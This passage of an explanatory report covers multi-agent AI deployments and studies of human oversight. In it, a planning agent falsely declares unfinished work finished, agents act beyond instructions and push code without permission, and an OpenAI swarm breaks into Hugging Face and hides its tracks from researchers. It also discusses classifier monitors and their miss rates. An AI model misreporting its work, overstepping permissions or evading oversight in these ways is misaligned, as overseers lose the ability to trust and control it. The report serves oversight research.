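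Agents can evidently do some of this shortening, but people still have to decide what is worth keeping. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. By mid-2026, it had more than 2,600 proposed changes open.

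## Deployments in software and science, where no full check exists

No program can fully check a web browser, a research report or a biological discovery the way a kernel can check every step of a proof. Tests cover part of what matters, and people have to judge the rest. Most accounts of large runs come from the companies that carried them out. These companies choose which runs to publish, seldom give the same task to a single agent for comparison, and often leave out how many hours their staff spent. According to Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing* (2026), no independent evaluation had confirmed by February 2026 that tools for running teams of agents reliably beat one developer working alone.

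### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, an early product in which one agent created others at run time. A lead agent made a plan and saved it outside its context window, so the plan would survive if the window overflowed. It then created child agents, typically three to five at a time, which searched in parallel. After reading their findings, the lead either created more children or finished, and a separate agent added the citations.

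With Claude Opus 4 as the parent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the children, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic gives only this relative gain and not the two scores, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. Separate context windows make it easier to use them well, but the test doesn't show how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens and good summaries of its earlier work.

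Short instructions caused problems early on. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and tools, and clear limits.

To grade the reports, Anthropic had a language model score their factual accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and use of tools. It started with about 20 test questions, which was enough to detect large improvements. People who tried the system noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over better sources such as academic PDFs. The automated tests had missed this. A grader that compares each claim with its cited page will pass a report that accurately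 repeats a bad page. Choice of sources was one of the grading criteria, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it added that criterion before or after people found the problem.

Users also complained that agents missed obvious information. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until it began recording every step.

### Planners that create planners

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published a detailed account of software agents that delegate recursively. Its engineer Wilson Lin adopted this design after simpler ones failed.

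Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system in which all agents at first had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which they locked while editing, and 20 agents ended up working at the speed of two or three. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. In a later version, one agent planned, delegated, reviewed and merged everything. It began to pause at random, do the work itself and declare the project finished when it wasn't.

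The final design in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* starts with a root planner that writes no code. When its task can be split, it creates a subplanner that takes full charge of one part and can create subplanners of its own. Each worker carries out a single task on its own copy of the code, then reports what it did, any concerns, and any departures from the plan. Planners keep receiving these reports after they have finished planning, so they can still respond to problems.

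Lin removed two checks. One was an "integrator" agent that controlled the quality of all changes, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. The other was a rule that the code had to be fully correct after every change. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin chose to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon. Because the code may never be entirely free of errors, Lin recommends preparing a separate, repaired copy for release.

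### Outsiders examine the browser

Cursor used this system to build a web browser from scratch. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once, and in roughly a week they wrote more than a million lines of Rust code. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin explains that once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it.

The agents could check their work by consulting the official web standards, comparing screenshots of their pages with reference images, and compiling the code (translating it into a program that can run). Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes.

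Cursor announced the browser on January 14, 2026. Two days later, a developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The developer also went back through about 100 commits, or saved changes, and found none that compiled cleanly. Recent changes were added to the code even though they failed the project's automated checks.

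At the system's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits take about six minutes, so the finding doesn't disprove Lin's claim that agents soon fix small errors. But Cursor had published the code without identifying a version that worked, and it seems not to have made the repaired copy that Lin later recommended.

Simon Willison, an independent developer, did get the browser running. In Lin's demonstration, pages from Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, didn't work because an agent had turned it off while others were still building the engine for it. Agents had also brought in outside software for parts of the browser they were supposed to write themselves.

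Lin attributes many of the faults to the instructions. They didn't specify which outside software was off limits, and a vague request to implement the web standards led agents to work on obscure features. The first version had a structure that could not grow into a full browser. This is the same problem as a bad root plan, except that a person wrote the faulty part.

The closest thing to a comparison run is a browser that embedding-shapes built in three days with a single Codex agent. It displays ordinary pages without any outside Rust packages and has 20,000 lines of code, as Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, while Cursor's browser has about 1.6 million. The comparison is uneven, because Cursor's agents were attempting a much larger program and a skilled engineer directed the single agent. Still, the most visible achievement of Cursor's project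 was displaying real web pages, which evidently didn't require thousands of agents.

The human work in Cursor's project is also hard to measure. The agents needed no help during the week-long run, but Lin had spent weeks redesigning the harness and rewriting the instructions, and does not report how many hours this took.

### A database with a hidden test

Cursor's next large experiment had a much better test. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares the earlier system with a redesigned one at rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents worked in Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual, with no internet access and no copy of the original program. They didn't know about the test suite that would grade them, which contains millions of database queries with known answers. After each run, people at Cursor checked the code and records for cheating and shortcuts.

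Both systems had the same time and ran on the same four combinations of models:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly by the four-hour limit | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 in every role | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 in every role | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code in the finished engine, Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
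| Lines of code in the finished engine, Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |

All four runs of the new system eventually answered every query correctly. So did the old system with Fable 5 planning, but it needed six and a half times as much code as the new one. Both databases got the same score, although the larger one would be much harder to maintain. A perfect score is also weak evidence of other qualities that matter in a database, such as whether the data survives a power cut.

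Much of the old system's extra code came from poor coordination. Two planners would build the same component separately, and the Grok run ended up with three packages for handling SQL, the database's query language. In the new system, planners must make sure no two branches decide the same question. They record design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves conflicting edits.

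The new system also has several kinds of reviewer. Some read a worker's whole record, some see only its output, and some see only the code. Cursor also tried reviewers running on different models. Lin suspects that this layered review did much to keep quality up, because reviewers that make different mistakes can catch errors the others miss. That fits the earlier models of shared errors, but Cursor changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the reviewers contributed.

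The choice of models had little effect on quality but a large effect on cost. The run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. The run with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as the worker model cost $1,339, of which $411 was for workers.

The experiment is good evidence that the new system is better than the old one, but it doesn't show that a tree of agents was necessary, because none of the graded runs used only one agent. Cursor published the code from one additional run for others to examine. Lin writes that the code looked great at first glance but that Cursor had not analyzed it in depth.

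### An operating system and a compiler

In November 2026, Anthropic presented an operating system that more than 1,000 agents had built in eight days. One engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 the task and an empty folder, and the model coordinated agents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own kernel (the core of the operating system), drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

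Starting up on real hardware is a meaningful but narrow test. Many parts have to work together, but an operating system can start perfectly and still lose files when the disk is full or let one user read another's data. Business Today describes the system as a working prototype, but neither account gives test results, known defects or the engineer's hours, or mentions anyone outside Anthropic examining the system. The Fermat run that Anthropic published the same month used about as many agents, but it produced a proof that software could check in full.

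An earlier project had a more demanding test. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler that can compile the core of Linux. Linux is very large, and its developers did not write it with this compiler in mind, so it is hard to compile by luck or by tailoring the compiler to a few examples.

The 16 agents had no parent. Each usually picked the next most obvious problem and claimed it in the shared code. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, writes that most of the effort went into designing the environment so that Claude could tell how to make progress. This work took place before and between runs, so describing the agents as working without active supervision leaves it out.

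### Moving large programs to new code

Rewriting a program in another language or framework should be easier to check than building a new one. The old program defines the right behavior, so developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

Cursor tried this on its own product, replacing one user-interface framework, Solid, with another, React. The work took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the company's automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 13 working weeks just to read the added lines, several times longer than the agents took to write them.

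Accounts of even larger ports give less detail. The news digest *AI Research & Tools* mentions a rewrite of 750,000 lines in 11 days using Claude's workflows, but its one-line summary doesn't cover tests or defects. *What coders built with Claude Fable 5 in 24 hours* (Financial Express, 2026) repeats a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. The migration may have changed only a small fraction of those lines, and the article doesn't say how many agents took part or how Stripe checked the result.

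Business Today also reports that Fable 5.2 helped rewrite a Python service in Rust, and that the new version started about 26 times faster. Speed is easy to measure, but in a port it matters more whether the new program does the same things as the old one.

### Checking a discovery in biology

In science, the check often comes long after the agents have finished. Suppose a large team of agents searches public DNA databases and reports a new enzyme system. Software can search for similar sequences, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work.

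Checking whether the discovery is new can be just as hard. Another group may have found the same system in the same public data but not yet published it, so the agents could not find out by searching the literature.

The amount of human guidance would be easier to determine. A full record of the instructions, including those for any failed earlier searches, would show whether people had pointed the agents toward this family of enzymes. If they had, the biological result would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence of what agents can find by themselves.

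### More security flaws than people can confirm

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Claude Mythos to find vulnerabilities in important software, the agents found flaws faster than people could confirm and fix them. A suspected flaw is of little use to maintainers until someone has reproduced it, judged how serious it is, and written a fix that doesn't break anything else.

This is the problem of the overloaded reviewer from the earlier queueing model. Suppose agents report 100 suspected flaws a day and people can confirm 20. After 30 days, 2,400 are waiting. Doubling the number of agents would raise the backlog to 5,400, and people would still confirm only 20 a day. Having agents prove their findings would help more. For example, an agent could supply an input that makes the program crash, which a person or a program can test quickly. A crash doesn't show that a proposed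 repair is right, though, so the maintainers still have to review each repair.

For this reason, the number of vulnerabilities such a system reports is a poor measure of its output. Better measures are the number that people have confirmed and repaired, and the share of reports that turned out to be false alarms.

### Runaway spawning and spending

Early versions of Anthropic's Research system sometimes created 50 child agents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic then added effort rules to the instructions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison takes two to four children with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research justifies more than ten children. The model can exceed these limits because they are only instructions, unlike the caps enforced by Claude Code's harness.

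Cursor's old system ran out of control in a different way. With Grok 4.5, it produced 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's rate. Lin concludes that most of this was busywork. Agents kept editing the same files, and each conflict made more work for other agents. One file accumulated 7,771 conflicts as 1,173 agents worked on it. The rate of conflicts was still rising when Cursor paused the run.

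The run had about one conflict for every commit, which was a warning sign even though the run might have looked very productive on a progress screen. The cause was that too many agents needed the same files. A cap on the number of agents would have slowed the growth without removing that cause. The new system blocks further changes to a file that has grown too large until an agent has split it into smaller ones.

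Results also depend on the model. Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparison, but the model produced "runaway spirals" unlike anything seen with the others. Lin thinks it was more sensitive to literal and emphasized wording. Instructions that are safe with one model may therefore need retesting after an upgrade.

These cases, and the earlier complaint from a Codex user whose agents opened 248 sessions in two days, show several ways that spawning can go wrong, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because companies don't publish the share of runs they had to stop.

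### Removing child agents that don't help

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising some customers to use fewer child agents. Its *Building agents* (2026) says that many businesses had given each team or type of problem its own agent, so the software resembled the company's organization chart. One company used about a dozen specialist agents for a single customer service, which added delays and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

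The proposed alternative is a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions that it loads only when it needs them. In comparisons across several business deployments, this design frequently produced better results than either a team of child agents or one agent with a single long prompt, and it was often cheaper and faster. Anthropic particularly recommends using the single agent in place of agents that only route requests, make plans or cover one subject area.

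It still recommends child agents for checking work, for parallel tasks, and for jobs that need different permissions. There is also good reason to use them when quality drops measurably as the context window fills up, or when an agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

The advice is plausible, particularly for conversations. In a shopping assistant, the cart, the budget and the customer's preferences must all stay consistent, and every handoff uses tokens and time and may lose some of this information. Anthropic gave these reasons in September when it published a design for shopping agents, according to 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026). It also reported that shopping carts grew by up to 35% at retailers using its agent. That figure is the best case, and it doesn't compare one agent with several, so it isn't evidence for the choice of design.

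The comparisons across deployments are more relevant, but Anthropic's staff selected and ran them. The word "frequently" also implies that the single agent did not always win. However, Anthropic sells tokens by volume and has heavily promoted multi-agent tools, so advice that often reduces token use is not obviously in its commercial interest.

The software company Elastic found the opposite on cost when investigating security alerts. Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* compares two designs across 36,822 conversations in the company's operations. An alert cost $0.69 with a workflow of specialized agents and $3.42 with a single agent that had 14 skills. Jewitt puts the difference at 5.7 times, although the ratio of the two prices is about 5.

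Elastic's specialists had other advantages besides being separate agents. Fixed software gathered data from at least 15 sources before any agent started and closed low-risk alerts without using a model. An initial agent then made a first judgment, and the specialists worked only on the uncertain cases, each following a method written into its instructions. The single agent had to work out which skills it needed for each alert. With the same preparation and a fixed method, it might have closed much of the gap. Price is also only half of the comparison, since a missed attack could cost far more than the $2.73 saved on an alert.

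Jewitt still recommends the single agent for analysts whose questions may change direction during an investigation. Anthropic's reasoning about shoppers is similar. Specialized agents suit work that arrives in the same form thousands of times, where developers can decide in advance how to divide the work and test that division.

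## Studies of people who supervise and review agents

Nearly every system described so far leaves some decisions to a person. The formulas for checking used *d*, the share of faults that a checker catches, and several studies from 2026 give an idea of what *d* is for people. Most of these studies followed programmers working with one agent or a few, so they apply only indirectly to large trees of agents.

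### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how much freedom people give agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

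Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped using it early.

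TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports human oversight in about 67% of complex cases, such as writing a compiler, compared with 87% of simple ones. Complex tasks take more steps, which probably explains some of the difference.

People nearly always approve Claude Code's permission requests. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March) and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The August article also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. A high approval rate isn't a fault in itself, because most requests are harmless. If 99% of requests were harmless, a person who approved only 97% would be too strict.

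Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections may just mean that the user wanted something else, but that is worth finding out before 125 leaf agents start work on the wrong task.

### A test with planted dangerous commands

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, but never ran that command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

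The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

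Fatigue seems to matter too. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that fall could be due to which testers reached 50 requests, since those who click through quickly get there sooner. But if fatigue does lower the rate, it is a problem for trees of agents, because a user would pass 50 requests in a single run if each agent in the 85-agent tree asked for permission just once.

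The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary use. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a deleted file wouldn't have harmed them, and people may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic was also testing its own product. However, its data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the sample excludes unflagged sessions.

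The classifier also does worse on less obvious cases. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed about one in six of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned then that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the August article still recommends that people review changes to such systems.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid individual and team plans in August. It returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. People therefore see far fewer requests, and the ones they see are more likely to matter. They may pay more attention to these, but the experiment didn't test that.

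### Code review after the arrival of AI

The best-known figures on human review come from Faros AI, a firm that sells analytics to engineering departments and so benefits if managers worry about bottlenecks. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* summarizes data from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. With AI coding assistants, developers merged 98% more code changes, and review time rose by 91%.

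The 91% figure is ambiguous in the summary. If each change took 91% longer to review, total review time almost quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8). If total review time rose by 91%, the time per change fell slightly.

The follow-up, Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), covers 22,000 developers and compares periods of low and high AI use within the same organizations. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the wait for a first review by 156.6%. Time in review includes time when nobody is looking at the change, so reviewers did not necessarily spend five times as long reading. Production incidents per change more than tripled. These are correlations, and other things at those organizations may have changed over the same two years.

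The best independent measurement, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at a single software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

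By the end, AI was the labeled author of about 90% of changes. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
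| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the increase in changes without human review because the total number of changes also grew. Of every 100 changes at the start, 11 had no human review. If the growth figure covers the same period, there were 310 changes at the end for every 100 at the start, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

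The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number that reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers evidently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved the rest without comment. The queueing model predicts this overload, which resembles the backlog of unconfirmed security flaws in Project Glasswing, except that here the changes were approved instead of left waiting.

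Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have done the job about as well as people, or much of the earlier human review may have caught few serious faults. The measures are too coarse to settle the question, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss hard-to-maintain code and production incidents, which rose steeply in Faros's data.

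He and colleagues also found a much smaller delay than Faros's fivefold increase: AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. But they compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, so their estimate would miss any delay from a long queue that slowed every change equally. They did find that total time from first edit to merging rose across the company.

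### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes its tests

Human review can still find a lot when people have time for it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four open-source maintainers to judge AI-written code. The code was written for real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts an answer as correct if it passes a set of automated tests.

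Maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They judged about half of the changes that passed the tests not good enough to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some failed to fix the original problem.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a single reviewer's verdict is a noisy measure. METR's estimate of one-half allows for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. But with only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty.

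Maintainers would probably reject a smaller share of the code that agents write today than they did in the study. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after feedback. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems.

The reviewers in this study also had close to the best conditions for finding faults, because the human-written fixes averaged about 17 lines and the maintainers knew the projects well. By comparison, Cursor's migration to React added 266,000 lines. A parent agent that accepts its children's code because the tests pass will let through the kinds of faults that these maintainers found, and no person is likely to read enough of the code to find them.

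### When the agent has a preference

Reviewers may also be too ready to accept an agent's judgment when no answer is plainly wrong. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to do a realistic statistical analysis that included decisions with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to read ambiguous evidence. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

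Because assignment was random, the agent's favored option would match the analyst's own choice at most about half of the time if the agent had no influence, however good the analyst's judgment. Given this figure, the agent must have changed many decisions.

This differs from missing a dangerous command because the analysts were not necessarily making mistakes. The questions had several defensible answers, and taking advice on a close call saves time. The danger is greater when the same model advises on hundreds of such calls. If it favors the same kind of answer each time, that preference affects all of the decisions, even though a person approved each one. In a tree of agents, the person usually sees less of the evidence than these analysts did, because child agents have already made most of the choices.

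### One developer's record

The software newsletter Tech Trenches published its author's detailed account of supervising Claude Code through 17 code changes in two repositories. After the agent had written the code, the work needed 32 corrections, nearly two per change. None of the faults became a bug in the live product.

Two child agents criticized the plan before any code existed. In one project, they found eight problems on the first pass and four more on the second, including a width setting that would have changed the page for every user. The same kind of reviewers then read the finished code and found seven problems in the first round and five in the next two. The most serious fault found in the 17 changes, caught by a reviewer running on the same model as the agent that wrote it, would have let any user write to any other user's chat by altering an identifier in the request.

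The developer caught problems that the reviewers had approved. The code hid the button for copying a message, along with the rating buttons, from users who weren't logged in. Both reviewers defended this on the grounds that such users should have read-only access, but copying text changes nothing on the server, so there was no reason to hide that button. The reviewers had checked whether the code enforced the rule correctly but not whether the rule made sense. The agent also pushed code to the shared repository twice without permission, so the developer wrote a standing rule against it.

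The developer's most effective intervention seems to have come before the review stage. The agent had been building parts of the interface from memory and getting the icons, colors and borders wrong, so the developer required it to look up the design first. The developer estimated that this rule eliminated about 80% of the rounds of interface corrections.

This is one developer's account of their own method, with no comparison group, and faults can take months to appear. Still, it gives a concrete example of agents doing the repetitive checking while a person questions the assumptions. The developer also read the plans and the code closely, which gets harder with every agent added.

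### How many agents one person can follow

Few measurements exist of how many AI agents one person can supervise. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, the head of a company, reports running between five and 20 agents at a time and coping well with about six. With 15, Danjou forgot what some of them were working on and approved messages without properly reading them.

Danjou borrows a formula from research on people who control several robots, which Olsen and Goodrich published in 2004:

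agents per person = time an agent works usefully unattended / attention it needs each time.

That research calls the number of agents one person can supervise "fan-out", which is unrelated to the number of children a parent agent creates. One person could supervise six agents, about Danjou's limit, if each works for two minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The number rises to 96 if each works for eight hours and then needs five minutes.

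The formula suggests that the right number of agents depends on the kind of work. It also leaves out several factors that lower the limit in practice. Agents don't take turns, so their requests arrive together. Switching between tasks also takes time, and Danjou cites research by Gloria Mark that found people need more than 20 minutes to return fully to an interrupted task. Danjou also summarizes research on drones by Missy Cummings, in which operators with too many vehicles stopped noticing when something was wrong.

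The numerator is harder to measure. A person can leave an agent alone for eight hours only if the work will still be useful at the end and the agent won't do any damage before then. If an agent goes wrong without reporting it, it will seem to its supervisor to need no attention.

There is little evidence about which displays or summaries help. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes practices from its own staff. Agents collect their questions so that a person can answer them in one pass. They also repeat the background needed to answer and limit how many items each person sees at once. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to decide what reaches people, and some cap the work agents do in a day so that review stays manageable. One manager had people review every decision at first, then taught the agents which kinds to bring to a person.

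These ideas are sensible, and Danjou also found that reviewing several agents' work together helped more than any tool. But Anthropic gives no measurements of how many faults people catch with and without them. A shorter summary reduces the time reviewers spend on each agent, but it can also hide a fault, as when a child agent doesn't report that it left six files unopened. Researchers could test this by planting the same faults in the output of a tree of agents and showing reviewers either the full records, a summary, or a summary with links to the evidence.

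### The dispute over large swarms

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that the law should forbid large swarms.

Davenport's best evidence is an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on a test. They found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* reports that the agents divided up the tasks and hid their tracks from human researchers. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, they formed teams without prompting. Someone reading one agent's record would have seen only a small part of this.

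The incident is strong evidence that large groups of agents can do harm that nobody is watching for, but weaker evidence for a limit of ten. David Krueger, a safety researcher who wants a moratorium on AI development, told CBS News that OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails for the test, so the number of agents was not the only unusual condition. Davenport cites no measurement for the figure of ten. The testers who missed 86% of dangerous commands were each supervising a single coding session, so a small number of agents doesn't guarantee good oversight.

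A ban would also stop runs that seem to have been well contained, such as the sandboxed, 1,000-agent formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Developers of large agent teams generally accept that nobody can follow every agent, so they rely on sandboxes, automated monitoring and checks on the results. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a manager agent that keeps verifying its helpers' work and brings people only the decisions they have to make. He suggests that some users may already run hundreds or thousands of agents this way. Anthropic's classifier checks the instructions when an agent delegates and the child agent's actions when the child reports back. People may not need to design the team either. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he no longer thinks people will have to work out how to organize agents,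 because the models have learned to do it themselves.

The planted-command experiment is the best evidence for this position, since the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did and wasn't affected by fatigue. But catching 89% of them is not enough for a very large team of agents. If the agents attempted 20 such commands, and the classifier's misses were independent, at least one would get through about 90% of the time. The classifier also judges one action at a time, while a group of agents can do harm through many actions that each look harmless.

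Checking results has a different limitation, because it doesn't show how the agents reached them. Lean could confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, but Davenport notes that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its 10,000 agents had used data from a human researcher who was close to a solution. Agents that monitor other agents may also share their blind spots. Davenport quotes a Google DeepMind paper that relies on this kind of monitoring but describes it as an unsolved problem.

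Davenport is probably right that nobody can supervise a large swarm by watching it, but the number of agents seems a poor basis for a legal limit. Five agents with the passwords to a hospital's live systems could do more damage than 1,000 in a sealed sandbox. Rules about what agents can access would fit the evidence better, but they work only if the sandbox contains the agents, which it failed to do at OpenAI.

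### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where circumstances require, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output, and stop it safely. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside these rules. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the date depends on that amendment. The article sets no maximum number of agents per person and no minimum share of faults an overseer must catch. It also doesn't specify whether a person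 must be able to follow each child agent or only the system as a whole. A button that stops the root agent and everything below it would partly meet the requirement, but a person who reads only the root's final summary would be unlikely to notice a malfunction in an agent three layers below it.
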